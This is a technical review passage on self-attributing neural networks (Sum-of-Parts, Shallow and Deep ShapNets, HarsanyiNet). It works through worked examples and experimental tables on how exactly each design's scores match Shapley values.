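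With three inputs, the function is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. We can give the full set a weight of 1, the sets {2} and {1, 3} a weight of −1 each, and all other sets a weight of 0. Each input's score then cancels out of the weighted sum. The function equals 2 on the full set and 0 on the other two, so its weighted sum is 2, and no scores can have a total error below 2. Scores of 0, 1 and 0 give a total error of exactly 2.

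The theorem in *Sum-of-Parts* guarantees that any dual solution gives a valid bound, but it does not establish how large that bound is. For example, setting all the weights to zero satisfies the conditions but gives a bound of zero. To see how large the bound gets, You and colleagues solved the problem by computer for 2 to 20 inputs and fitted exponential curves to the results. The paper therefore calls exponential growth a conjecture, although DebugML's blog post *sum of parts* and a workshop poster by You and colleagues call it a theorem.

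Exponential growth is easy to prove for these two functions. When every input scores zero, the total insertion error for the overlapping products is 2·2^(n/3). This is the minimum once each block has at least three inputs, because every set with a nonzero output can be split into two disjoint parts with output zero, with no part used for more than one set. The argument for x₁·x₂ then applies to each set and its two parts. The curve printed in the paper, 4.778 + e^(1.332 + 0.198n), gives about 138 for 18 inputs, above the true minimum of 128. The constant 4.778 probably lacks a minus sign. For deletion, a single product is enough to show exponential growth. Equal scores are optimal by symmetry, and with an even number of inputs the minimum total is C(n, n/2) − 1, or 184,755 for 20 inputs.

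These totals overstate the problem, because the number of masked samples grows faster than the total error. The 128 units of insertion error for 18 inputs are spread over 262,144 sets, an average of about 0.0005 per set. The scores that achieve this are useless, since they are all zero and the correct output on the full sample is 2. The deletion result is stronger evidence against single-input scores, with an average error of 0.18 per set for 20 inputs.

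You et al. conclude that single-input models can't model high-dimensional data, but their bound doesn't establish this. It concerns only how well scores predict masked outputs, and the definition lets the weights depend on the whole input. A model with weights θ₁(x) = x₁x₂ and θ₂(x) = 0, and with h fixed at 1, has only single-input groups but computes the product x₁x₂ exactly. Its scores at (1, 1) are 1 and 0, and they still have a total insertion error of 1. The conclusion does hold for a basic neural additive model, in which each term depends on only one input.

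The paper also attributes the problem to "correlated features", but the theorems are about products, whose inputs interact even if they are statistically independent.

### Why m groups are enough for m terms

You and colleagues also prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups for zero insertion and deletion error, if terms that use the same inputs count as one. Each group contains the inputs of one term, and its score is the value of that term. The earlier example, a + 2b + 3ab + 6abc, needs the groups {a}, {b}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6.

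These scores are the dividends. A term vanishes when any of its inputs is zero, so it contributes only to the dividend of its own set. Zero insertion error means that the scores of the groups inside S add up to v(S) − v(∅) for every S, and only the dividends satisfy this. A function therefore needs one group for each nonzero dividend, excluding that of the empty set. An OR of two inputs needs three groups. A trained network with n inputs could need up to 2^n − 1, so a short list of groups is possible only if few of the network's dividends are nonzero. The theorem also gives no method for finding the groups when the polynomial is unknown.

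### The system

Sum-of-Parts (SOP) turns an existing network, called the backbone, into a self-attributing one. In the experiments with photographs, the backbone is a Vision Transformer, which divides each photograph into 196 square patches.

1. A group generator uses self-attention to rate the patches from up to 20 different starting points. Each rating produces one group, made up of the top 20% of patches, or about 39.
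2. The backbone makes a prediction from each group separately, with all other patches set to zero. Its parameters are frozen.
3. A group selector compares the backbone's internal representation of each group with the class under consideration and assigns the group a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the function that produces them, sparsemax, sets many of them to exactly zero.

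The output is the weighted sum of the group predictions. Training updates only the generator and the selector, using ordinary class labels and no examples of good groups. Selecting the top-rated 20% of patches for each group blocks the gradient that training needs. You et al. get around this by scaling each group's prediction during training by the attention on its selected patches minus the attention on the rest.

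DebugML gives the example of a goldfish photograph. The highest-weighted group contributes 0.3398 to the class "hen". Two other groups, which cover most of the fish's body, contribute 0.185 and 0.1554 to "goldfish", for a total of 0.3404. The scores let a user see how slightly the correct class outscored the wrong one and which patches supported the wrong one.

SOP averages the backbone's full outputs on each group, whereas the construction in the zero-error theorem adds up dividends. Each of these outputs contains the dividends of every set inside the group. Suppose the backbone computes the three-input example and SOP gives a weight of one half to each of the groups {a, b} and {b, c}. The backbone outputs 6 and 2 on these groups, so SOP returns 4, while the backbone returns 12 on all three inputs. The triple's dividend of 6 is missing from SOP's output because no group contains all three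 inputs. In general, SOP multiplies each dividend by the total weight of the groups that contain its whole set, so interactions that don't fit inside any group disappear. SOP is therefore a new model with its own accuracy, and its scores explain that model rather than the backbone.

### Results on three datasets

ImageNet-S consists of photographs with outlined objects, and You and colleagues used one image from each of 919 classes. CosmoGrid contains simulated maps of matter in the universe, from which a convolutional network estimates two physical constants. In MultiRC, a BERT language model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct.

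Most of the baselines were designed to explain networks that are already trained. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on masked inputs, and RISE averages outputs over random masks. The Sum-of-Parts paper converts these baselines by keeping the 20% of inputs with the highest scores and having the backbone predict from those inputs alone. It marks the converted versions with "-F".

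| Model | ImageNet-S error | CosmoGrid squared error | MultiRC error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, all inputs | 9.7% | 0.009 | 31.8% |
| SOP | 26.7% | 0.025 | 36.6% |
| SHAP-F | 30.6% | 0.028 | 45.5% |
| LIME-F | 32.7% | 0.049 | 47.5% |
| BagNet | 50.1% | – | – |
| FRESH | 53.7% | – | 38.6% |
| RISE-F | 73.2% | 0.036 | 36.6% |

SOP has the lowest error of the self-attributing models on both image tasks and ties with RISE-F on text. However, its error is nearly three times the backbone's on both ImageNet-S and CosmoGrid, and it runs the backbone 20 times for each prediction.

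The comparison gives SOP some advantages. Its groups can together cover much more of an image than the single group of each converted baseline. When You and colleagues varied the number of groups, the error levelled off at five and was six percentage points higher with two. With two groups, SOP's error would be roughly 33%, no better than that of LIME-F or SHAP-F with one. SHAP-F also had to estimate 196 scores from only 20 runs of the backbone. The version of FRESH tested here kept the backbone frozen, while the original trains a new predictor on the selected words.

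The groups match the outlined objects in ImageNet-S well. Their overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) averaged 0.630, compared with 0.511 for the next best method, FullGrad-F. But the groups did not clearly help people guess the model's predictions. In a test with 100 images, workers used the highlighted patches to guess which of four classes the model had predicted, and the margins of error were too large to show which method worked best.

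You et al. also report insertion and deletion scores, which are different measures from the errors in the theorems. They enlarge or shrink the groups in steps and record how the predicted probability changes. SOP had the best scores on both tests on ImageNet-S. On MultiRC it had the best insertion score but the worst deletion score (0.949, compared with 0.710 for FRESH; lower is better). They attribute this to redundancy, since one group can make up for what another loses, and argue that the deletion test favors models that depend on a few inputs, regardless of how faithful their explanations are.

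Working with cosmologists, they used the CosmoGrid groups to study which structures matter for predicting two constants, the density of matter and the strength of its fluctuations. Voids, large regions of low density, supplied on average 50.7% of the prediction for density and 41.5% for fluctuations. Dense clusters supplied 34.0% for density and 28.5% for fluctuations. DebugML had reported higher weights for clusters when predicting fluctuations than when predicting density, so the finding about clusters may depend on the version of the model or the analysis.

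### What the exact sum leaves open

You et al. measure fidelity as the gap between a model's prediction and the prediction implied by its summed scores. SOP's gap is exactly zero, as it is for every self-attributing network. But a model with a single group containing every input, with a weight of 1, would also have a gap of zero, and its explanation would not show which inputs mattered. The sum is informative only to the extent that the groups are small. Within each group of 39 patches, the backbone is as opaque as before, because one score combines the dividends of up to 2^39 sets.

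SOP masks the input before the backbone runs, so a group's prediction can't depend on patches outside the group. This is an advantage over designs that divide up a transformer's output at the end. *SAP-ViT* (2026), for example, splits each class score exactly into one term per patch, but self-attention has already mixed information between patches, so a patch's term can reflect the rest of the image.

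A patch outside every weighted group can still change SOP's prediction by changing which groups form, because the generator processes all the patches before it chooses any. Each group's weight also depends on how the group compares with the others. Users can't rely on the scores to predict what happens when they mask part of the image, because SOP would then form new groups and assign new weights.

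A selector that sees the whole input can even make the decision itself and pass it on through its choice of inputs. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed this on handwritten digits in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They used an existing method that trains a selector and a predictor together, and let the selector keep only one pixel of each image. The predictor was right 96% of the time because the pixel's position had become a code for the digit. SOP's frozen backbone can't learn such a code, but the generator could still work out the class from the whole image and pick patches that push the backbone towards it.

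You et al. tested whether the shapes of the groups leak an image's label by training classifiers to predict the label from the shapes alone, without the patch contents. A convolutional network reached 0.10% accuracy on SOP's groups, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, and 13.40% on FullGrad-F's. However, a linear classifier reached 2.62% on SOP's groups, about 26 times chance. You et al. give this result less weight because linear classifiers had similar success with most of the other methods, but it still means that SOP's groups carry some information about the label.

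Even a result at chance level would not rule out a leak. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem as conditional dependence, meaning that the choice of inputs provides information about the label beyond what their values provide. A classifier that never receives the values can't measure this. They also prove that several existing evaluation scores, including one that Jethani and colleagues proposed, fail to rank explanations without this dependence above those with it.

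Inputs that only determine which other inputs matter are especially easy to miss. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, imagine a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20 °C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days. Temperature matters every day, but a selector and predictor that learn together can treat a masked temperature as the signal for warm weather, so temperature never appears in the explanation of a warm day. *Hide&Seek* replaces masked inputs with random draws from the data, which are much harder to use as a signal than a fixed value. SOP replaces them with zeros. Its frozen backbone makes it harder for a masked temperature to become a signal, but its generator could still use the temperature to choose a group of sales figures and leave the temperature out, and the scores would still add up to the output.

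## ShapNets: exact scores for small interactions, inexact scores for large ones

A Sum-of-Parts score covers a whole group of inputs without dividing the credit among them. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) introduced ShapNets, which give every input its own score and add up the scores to make the prediction. A Shallow ShapNet's scores are exactly its Shapley values, but it can contain only interactions among a few inputs. A Deep ShapNet can contain interactions among all its inputs, but its scores can differ from its Shapley values.

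### The Shapley module

Both kinds of network consist of Shapley modules. A module contains a small neural network f that uses at most k inputs, usually two to four. It runs f on every masked version of those inputs, with a fixed reference value as the baseline for each, and applies the Shapley formula to the results. For two inputs with references r₁ and r₂, the score of the first is

½[f(x₁, x₂) − f(r₁, x₂)] + ½[f(x₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)].

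The module passes on the scores and discards f's output. Suppose f computes a + 2b + 3ab, the part of the three-input example that does not involve c. On the input (1, 1), f outputs 0 with both variables masked, 1 with only b masked, 2 with only a masked, and 6 with neither masked. So a's score is ½(6 − 2) + ½(1 − 0) = 2.5, and b's score is 3.5.

Since k inputs have 2^k masked versions, a module runs f four times for two inputs, 16 times for four and 1,024 times for ten, so k has to stay small. For a sample with 16 inputs, modules for all 120 pairs need 480 runs of their small networks, whereas enumerating every subset of the sample would produce 65,536 masked versions.

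Wang and colleagues call the general operation the Shapley transform. It replaces each input with that input's Shapley values for a chosen function. If the function has ten outputs, one for each class, every input gets ten scores. In a colour photograph, each pixel counts as one input, and its three colour values are masked together.

### Why the shallow network is exact

A Shallow ShapNet runs many modules side by side, often on overlapping sets of inputs. It adds up each input's scores across the modules, and the total over all inputs is the prediction.

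The proof that these scores are exact has three steps. First, a module's scores remain the Shapley values of its function f when all n inputs count as players. Inputs outside the module never change f, so they score zero, and every order of the module's own inputs remains equally likely. Second, by linearity, adding the scores of several modules gives the Shapley values of the sum F of their functions. Third, by efficiency, the scores add up to the prediction F(x) − F(r), where r is the vector of references. The prediction differs from F(x) only by a constant, which cancels out of every marginal contribution, so the scores are also the prediction's Shapley values.

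The three-input example needs only two modules. The module for {a, b} gives 2.5 and 3.5, as above. A module for {a, b, c} that computes 6abc gives each input 2. The totals are 4.5, 5.5 and 2, the same values the full table of eight outputs gave.

The third step also makes the prediction always zero on the reference, so a regression model may need an added constant. The second step applies only to sums, so if a softmax turns the class scores into probabilities, the explanation is exact for the scores but not for the probabilities.

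A Shallow ShapNet is an additive model of order k, so it has no dividends above order k. With modules of two inputs, it cannot represent the term 6abc. More generally, it cannot represent a product of k + 1 inputs, or the rule that outputs 1 when an odd number of k + 1 binary inputs are on. Order is the only limit in principle, because any function without dividends above order k is a model of this kind. In practice, the number of modules is also a limit. A 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 15.6 billion sets of four, so the designer has to choose which of them get a module.

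How much this restriction reduces accuracy depends on the data. Enouen and Liu (2025) note in *InstaSHAP* that models that sum functions of one or two inputs are often as accurate as the best models on tabular data. In their experiments classifying birds in photographs, such models were much less accurate than deep networks.

### Stacking modules to reach larger interactions

A Deep ShapNet stacks several Shapley transforms, which is possible because each transform outputs one position for each input. With 16 inputs, the first layer has eight modules, each of which takes one pair of inputs. The next layer pairs every position with one from a different pair, following a pattern from the fast Fourier transform. After four layers and 32 modules, every position can depend on all 16 inputs. For images, Wang and colleagues replace the matrix multiplication in a convolution with Shapley modules,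 and later layers combine pixels that are farther apart. The final layer's scores are the explanation, and their sum is the prediction.

Each layer computes exact Shapley values, but only for its own function and inputs. A small network shows why this is not enough. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ all equal 1, with reference values of 0.

1. Layer one has a module for x₁·x₂ and passes x₃ on unchanged. It produces z₁ = z₂ = x₁x₂/2 and z₃ = x₃, which here are ½, ½ and 1.
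2. Layer two computes z₁ + z₂·z₃. The first position gets all of z₁, which is ½. The product is also ½, and positions 2 and 3 share it equally.

The network's scores are therefore ½, ¼ and ¼. In terms of the original inputs, however, the network computes x₁x₂/2 + x₁x₂x₃/2. Its only nonzero dividends are ½ for the pair {x₁, x₂} and ½ for all three inputs. The Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are therefore ¼ + 1/6 = 5/12 each, and that of x₃ is 1/6. Exchanging x₁ and x₂ never changes the output, yet the network gives x₁ twice the score of x₂.

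The error arises because layer two treats z₁ and z₂ as separate players, although masking x₁ in the sample sets both to zero. When layer two masks z₁ alone, it evaluates its function at (0, ½, 1). No masked version of the sample can produce that input, because the second position still holds an effect that requires x₁.

The scores also depend on how the network arranges its calculation. If layer two computed z₂ + z₁·z₃ instead, every output would stay the same, because z₁ and z₂ are always equal, but x₁ and x₂ would swap scores. Sundararajan and Najmi had raised the same objection in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) to Deep SHAP, an approximation that divides an ordinary network's output backwards through its layers. For x₁x₂x₃, the Shapley values are 1/3 each, but Deep SHAP gives ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network calculates x₁x₂ first, and ½, ¼ and ¼ if it calculates x₂x₃ first.

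### What remains proved

Wang and colleagues prove that the deep version has two properties, local accuracy and missingness. Local accuracy, another name for efficiency, holds by definition because the network predicts by adding up the scores. Missingness means that an input equal to its reference value gets a score of zero. In the first layer, masking such an input changes nothing, so its position becomes zero. Zero is the reference value in all later layers, so the position stays at zero by the same argument.

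Missingness is weaker than the null-player axiom, which concerns inputs that don't affect the output at any value. Suppose layer two in the example computes z₁ − z₂. The prediction is then zero for every sample, so no input has any effect, but x₁ and x₂ score ½ and −½. Multiplying this function by 100 changes the scores to 50 and −50 while the prediction stays at zero, so the size of the prediction doesn't limit the error.

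The opposite mistake is possible too. If layer two computes z₂ + z₃, then x₁ scores zero, although masking it lowers the prediction from 1.5 to 1. The network may therefore use an input that scores zero, even when that input differs from its reference.

Lundberg and Lee's account of SHAP includes a third property, consistency, which requires that an input's score not fall if all its marginal contributions rise or stay the same. Deep ShapNets can violate it. A network that computes z₁ − z₂ and one that always outputs zero have the same marginal contributions but different scores. Wang and colleagues cite Lundberg and Lee's claim that only Shapley values have all three properties, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this is false unless symmetry is also required. For example, if the inputs of x₁x₂x₃ are always unmasked in the same order and each is credited with the change it causes, the last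 input gets 1 and the others 0, and all three properties hold. The proof that Shallow ShapNets are exact uses linearity, so it doesn't depend on Lundberg and Lee's claim.

### Accuracy in the 2021 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested their networks on one artificial regression problem, two tabular datasets and three sets of small images. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications. For the tabular data, the ordinary network uses about as much computation as the Deep ShapNet. For the images, it is a convolutional network with the same number of layers and parameters.

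| Dataset | Deep ShapNet | Shallow ShapNet | Ordinary network | Additive model without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast (8 inputs) | 58.5 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Breast cancer (30 inputs) | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| MNIST | 99.50 | – | 99.17 | – |
| FashionMNIST | 91.95 | – | 91.68 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.06 | – | 79.96 | – |

The ShapNet structure loses little accuracy on the tabular datasets. The results do not show that larger interactions help, since a model with no interactions was the best of the four on both datasets.

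The artificial problem is also a poor test. Its target is the sum of the squares of 16 inputs, plus their product and random noise. Each input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the product never exceeds about 0.000015, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. No network could learn the 16-way interaction from such data, and the Shallow ShapNet had the lowest error.

The image results are better evidence for the deep design. The deep ShapNet beat the convolutional network on all three datasets, but it had the advantage of more computation. A ShapNet needs roughly four times as much as an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters. The best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the time was 99.70%. Wang and colleagues did not test the shallow version on images. Chen and colleagues later did, and found it far less accurate than the deep one.

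### How far the deep scores were from Shapley values

The approximation error can be measured on small inputs. Wang and colleagues add up the absolute errors of all the scores, then divide by the sum of the true Shapley values and by the number of inputs. For classifiers, they average this error over the classes, weighting each class by its predicted probability. The table compares a trained Deep ShapNet's own scores with two approximations applied to the same network.

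| Dataset | Own scores | Deep SHAP | KernelSHAP, 77 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial regression | 0.0050 | 3.71 | 0.0049 |
| Yeast | 0.0504 | 0.307 | 0.0147 |
| Breast cancer | 0.0167 | 0.120 | 0.0369 |

*Shapley Explanation Networks* describes the deep scores as similar to the true Shapley values. The errors it reports look small partly because it divides them by the number of inputs. Without that division, they add up to about 40% of the explained output on Yeast and 50% on breast cancer, compared with 33% in the worked example above. On Yeast, KernelSHAP was more accurate than the deep scores with only 77 masked samples, and with its default settings it was exact, because eight inputs have only 256 subsets.

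For untrained Deep ShapNets, the average error was 0.0000013, but the standard deviation over 100 trials was 0.734. Both figures can be right only if some errors were negative. The error formula gives a negative number whenever the Shapley values sum to less than zero, so large positive and negative errors probably cancelled out in the average.

The Shallow ShapNet's error on Yeast was 0.0000002, which is consistent with rounding. On breast cancer the error was 0.00012, but the "true" values there were estimates based on 65,536 samples from about a billion subsets.

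*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that most sampling methods are correct on average and become more precise with more samples, but it classes the scores of Deep ShapNets as biased. Running a Deep ShapNet again doesn't reduce the error from stacking, because it gives the same scores.

On MNIST, where exact values were infeasible to compute, Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores identified important pixels by removing pixels to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. The Deep ShapNet's scores worked better than those of five other methods, including Deep SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They also ranked first among the methods when the researchers removed the top-scoring pixels, and second when they removed the lowest-scoring ones. These tests support the ranking of the pixels, but inaccurate Shapley values can also produce a good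 ranking.

### Speed, and training with the scores

A ShapNet produces its explanation along with its prediction, with no extra computation. On an untrained network with 16 inputs, 1,000 explanations took 20 seconds on a CPU, compared with 46 seconds for Deep SHAP and 599 for KernelSHAP at its default settings. Deep SHAP took 9 seconds on an ordinary network with as many parameters as the ShapNet, so the ShapNet is faster only when the alternative is to explain a network that takes as much computation to run.

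Because the scores are available at every training step, the training objective can penalise them. Wang and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on the sum of the absolute scores, which favours explanations with few important inputs. They also tried an L∞ penalty on the largest absolute score, which spreads importance more evenly. They suggest using the L∞ penalty when a system relies on several sensors and an attacker might take over one.

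On the breast cancer dataset, the L1 penalty raised the sparsity of the scores from 0.21 to 0.84 and left accuracy at 96.0%. The L∞ penalty reduced the variation between scores (standard deviation divided by mean) from 2.04 to 1.28, and accuracy fell to 95.7%. On the Yeast dataset, both penalties raised accuracy from 58.7% to 59.2%, but the L1 penalty had almost no effect on sparsity.

A low score is not enough in the sensor example, because the network that computes z₂ + z₃ depends on x₁ but gives it a score of zero. A penalty on the scores would not detect this. A more direct test is to remove inputs and observe the output. When Wang and colleagues did this on MNIST, the L∞ penalty made the network more robust to losing its roughly 50 top-scoring pixels.

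Missingness also allows a network to skip computation, because an input's position stays at zero once it reaches zero, and a module whose positions are all zero doesn't need to be run. On MNIST, most of the intermediate values could be set to zero with almost no loss of accuracy, especially after training with the L1 penalty. Wang and colleagues left the resulting savings in computation to future work.

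### Using a Deep ShapNet's scores

The deep version guarantees that the scores have the correct total and that an input at its reference value gets a score of zero, a property called missingness. Missingness may cover fewer inputs than expected. In the MNIST experiments, the reference value was 0, but rescaling gave black background pixels a value of about −0.42, so missingness did not apply to the background.

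Each layer's scores are also exact for that layer, which is why *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as layer-wise. They show how the layer's function uses the positions it receives, but there is no proven bound on how far the final scores can be from the Shapley values of the original inputs. A user can check the final scores by computing every masked output if there are up to about 20 inputs, or by comparing them with an independent estimate from sampling if there are more.

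The same limits apply when separate models form a chain, as when a bank's model uses a credit score from another company. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, pass scores back through such a chain. The scores add up to the correct total at every step, but two chains that compute the same function can get different scores. The paper recommends the method for debugging and finding leads to investigate, and suggests exact methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, advice that also suits Deep ShapNets.

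ViaSHAP, a later design from *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025), avoids the stacking problem by comparing the scores with the output of the whole network. An unrestricted network produces one score per input and predicts their sum. During training, it also runs on randomly masked samples, and the loss penalises it when the scores of the remaining inputs do not add up to its output on the masked sample.

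Alkhatib and colleagues prove that the scores are exact if training reaches the global minimum of this penalty. Their proof relies on the three properties that Sundararajan and Najmi showed to be insufficient, but a different argument supports the result for a sufficiently flexible network. Moving credit between the inputs of one sample while keeping the total fixed doesn't change the network's predictions. At the minimum, no such move can reduce the penalty, and among scores with a given total, the Shapley values minimize it. However, the theorem doesn't bound the error of a network that stops short of the global minimum, and ordinary training doesn't prove that the network has reached it.

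## HarsanyiNet: a network built so that its Shapley values are exact

A Deep ShapNet's scores go wrong because each layer divides credit among positions in the layer below, and several of those positions can depend on the same original input. HarsanyiNet, published by Chen and colleagues in 2023, avoids this by tracking which original inputs each internal unit depends on. A unit stays at zero unless all of those inputs are present, so whatever it adds to the output belongs to a single dividend. Dividing each unit's contribution equally among its original inputs then gives the network's exact Shapley values, however many inputs interact.

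### A unit tied to a set of inputs

Each unit has a receptive field, the set R of inputs tied to it, and must meet two requirements:

- Inputs outside R never affect the unit's value.
- Masking any input in R sets the unit's value to zero.

Together, these determine the unit's value on all 2^n masked versions of a sample. If the unit's value on the full sample is z, its value is z on every masked version that keeps all of R and 0 on the others.

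The units sit in a series of blocks. A unit in the first block takes its values from the inputs, after the network has subtracted the baseline, so a masked input arrives as 0. A unit in a later block takes its values from units in earlier blocks. The inputs or units that feed a unit are its children, and the unit processes them in three steps:

1. A linear operation computes a weighted sum of the children's values.
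2. An AND operation keeps this sum if every child is nonzero and otherwise replaces it with zero.
3. A ReLU turns a negative result into zero.

The network's output for a class is a weighted sum of all the units in all the blocks. Early units connect directly to the output, so a small set of inputs can affect it without being combined into a larger set. Unit values are never negative, so the network represents negative dividends through negative output weights.

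In the first block, a unit's receptive field is its set of children. In later blocks, it is the union of its children's receptive fields. If one of a unit's two children depends on a and b and the other depends on c, the unit's receptive field is {a, b, c}. Masking b sets the first child to zero, and the AND operation then sets the parent to zero. Repeating this argument block by block proves the second requirement at any depth. The first requirement holds because a unit receives information only through its children.

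### How training chooses the children

Each possible child of a unit has a trainable number τ, and the unit includes the child if τ is positive. This choice is a step function of τ, flat everywhere except for the jump at zero, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Chen and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the hard choice but the gradients with the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. The choices are fixed after training, so each unit has the same receptive field for every sample.

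HarsanyiNet has two versions. The Harsanyi-MLP, for tabular data, has three blocks of 100 units, and each unit starts with ten random children from the previous block. The Harsanyi-CNN, for images, usually has ten blocks. Each unit's children come from a small window around its location in the previous block, and the unit starts with about half of the candidates in that window. A convolutional network computes many features, or channels, at each location. In the Harsanyi-CNN, all channels at one location have the same children and therefore the same receptive field, so they count as one unit.

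Receptive fields can grow quickly with depth. If every first-block unit used three random inputs out of 12, a second-block unit with ten random children would cover more than 11 inputs on average. A unit that covers every input adds equally to all their Shapley values. If a network relied mainly on such units, its Shapley values would be exact but nearly equal, so a user would learn little from them.

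### Dividing each unit's contribution

A unit that outputs z when all of R is present, and 0 otherwise, is a multiple of one of the simple games in Shapley's uniqueness proof. Its only dividend is z, for the set R. Dividends are linear, so a unit with output weight w contributes w·z to the network's dividend for R. Dividing this amount equally among the members of R gives the formula for the Shapley values:

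φ(i) = Σ w(u) · z(u) / |R(u)|, summed over all units u whose receptive field contains i.

One run of the network produces all the values z(u). The formula then needs at most one addition per input-unit pair, so the extra computation is O(nM) for n inputs and M units. With 12 inputs and 300 units, that is at most 3,600 additions. Explaining a different class requires only that class's output weights.

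The three-input example needs four units.

| Receptive field | Unit's value | Output weight | Share for each input in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a, b | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 6 | 2 |

The shares add up to 4.5 for a, 5.5 for b and 2 for c, as before. All four units fit in the first block. The third can compute (a + b)/2 and the fourth (a + b + c)/3, each followed by the AND operation. Masking c turns off only the fourth unit and leaves an output of 6, and the other masked outputs also match the original table. The network matches a + 2b + 3ab + 6abc when every input is 0 or 1, but not at values in between, because these units add their inputs instead of multiplying them.

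The formula also gives the right answer in the example where the Deep ShapNet failed, in which the output was x₁x₂/2 + x₁x₂x₃/2 and all three inputs were 1. A HarsanyiNet can represent this output with one unit for the pair x₁, x₂ and a later unit with two children, one that depends on the pair and one that depends on x₃. Both units have a value of 1 and an output weight of ½. The formula divides the later unit's ½ equally among the three inputs in its field, rather than between its two children. The scores are therefore 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, the true Shapley values.

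The units supply every nonzero dividend, so besides Shapley values, a user can calculate from the same run the network's output on any masked version of the sample and exact pair scores under any of the interaction indices. In the example, the third unit shows that a and b together add 3, which their Shapley values do not reveal.

### The smoothed AND operation

A switch that is either fully on or fully off is hard to train, so Chen and colleagues use a smooth version. For a unit with k children whose values are z₁ to z_k, they multiply the weighted sum by

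[tanh(γz₁) · tanh(γz₂) · … · tanh(γz_k)]^(1/k),

where γ is a positive constant. The factor lies between 0 and 1. Since tanh(0) is 0, a single child at zero still makes the whole product zero. The factor also depends on nothing except the children. Both requirements therefore still hold, and the scores are exact for the network with the smooth operation, with no approximation error from the smoothing.

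The smoothing changes what the network computes. If a unit's two children have values of 0.01 and 2, the hard AND would keep their whole sum. The smooth version keeps 87% of it with γ = 100, the setting for tabular data, and about 10% with γ = 1, the setting for the main image experiments. Replacing the smooth operation with the hard one after training would produce a different network with different Shapley values.

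The smooth formula also requires non-negative children, because a negative product may have no real root. The ReLU ensures this for every block after the first, and the image networks also apply a ReLU before the first block. For a table with negative entries, the first block would need a variant, such as one based on absolute values.

### Accuracy and error in the 2023 comparison

Chen and colleagues compared HarsanyiNet with both ShapNets on two image datasets and three tabular ones. In the tabular tasks, the networks predict income from 12 inputs (Census), assign yeast proteins to classes from 8 inputs (Yeast) and detect commercials in television news from 10 inputs (TV news). The error is the root mean squared difference between a sample's scores and its true Shapley values, averaged over samples.

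| Dataset | HarsanyiNet accuracy | HarsanyiNet error | Shallow ShapNet accuracy | Shallow ShapNet error | Deep ShapNet accuracy | Deep ShapNet error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.16% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 40.18% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 93.85% | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.34% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 20.48% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 73.51% | 0.409 |
| Census | 84.57% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 84.14% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 84.72% | 0.412 |
| Yeast | 59.91% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 57.17% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 59.70% | 0.127 |
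| TV news | 82.20% | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 79.72% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 82.46% | 0.239 |

Errors of around 10⁻⁷ are rounding errors, so HarsanyiNet and the Shallow ShapNet are both exact in practice. The Shallow ShapNet's exactness comes with very low accuracy on images, because it can represent only interactions among a few inputs. The designs differ much less in accuracy on the tabular datasets. The Deep ShapNet was more accurate than HarsanyiNet by 0.15 percentage points on Census and 0.26 on TV news.

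HarsanyiNet's accuracy lead over the Deep ShapNet on images depends on whose Deep ShapNet results one uses. Chen and colleagues ran the released code ten times and reported the best run, which reached 73.51% on CIFAR-10 and 93.85% on MNIST. Wang and colleagues had reported 82.06% and 99.50% for their own network. Against those figures, HarsanyiNet leads by 7 points instead of 16 on CIFAR-10 and is slightly behind on MNIST.

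The researchers computed the true Shapley values for the tabular data by running each network on every masked sample, at most 4,096 per explanation. This is impossible for a whole image, so they picked 12 variables at random from the foreground of each image and treated only those as players. They kept all the other variables at their original values when testing HarsanyiNet, but set them to zero when testing the ShapNets. The image errors for HarsanyiNet and the ShapNets therefore come from different games.

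Keeping the other variables present also changes the scores. If c is always present in the three-input example, only a and b share the triple's 6, and their scores rise to 5.5 and 6.5. The 12-variable test therefore confirms an adapted version of the formula, in which each unit's contribution goes only to the selected inputs in its field. It doesn't directly test the scores a user would see for a whole image.

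For whole images, HarsanyiNet's scores could only be checked against estimates from random sampling. On MNIST, they differed from the estimates by 0.017 after 5,000 rounds of sampling and by 0.012 after 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the difference fell from 0.007 to 0.004. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds should reduce it by about 29%. The MNIST difference fell by about that much, and the CIFAR-10 difference fell somewhat more. The remaining gap is probably sampling error, as the theorem implies.

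Fast approximations did poorly on the same networks. Deep SHAP had errors of 0.701 on Census, 1.311 on Yeast and 0.758 on TV news. FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict the Shapley values of the first, had errors of 0.270, 0.467 and 0.526. These errors were all measured on HarsanyiNets, whose units switch off completely when one input is missing, and the two methods might do better or worse on ordinary networks.

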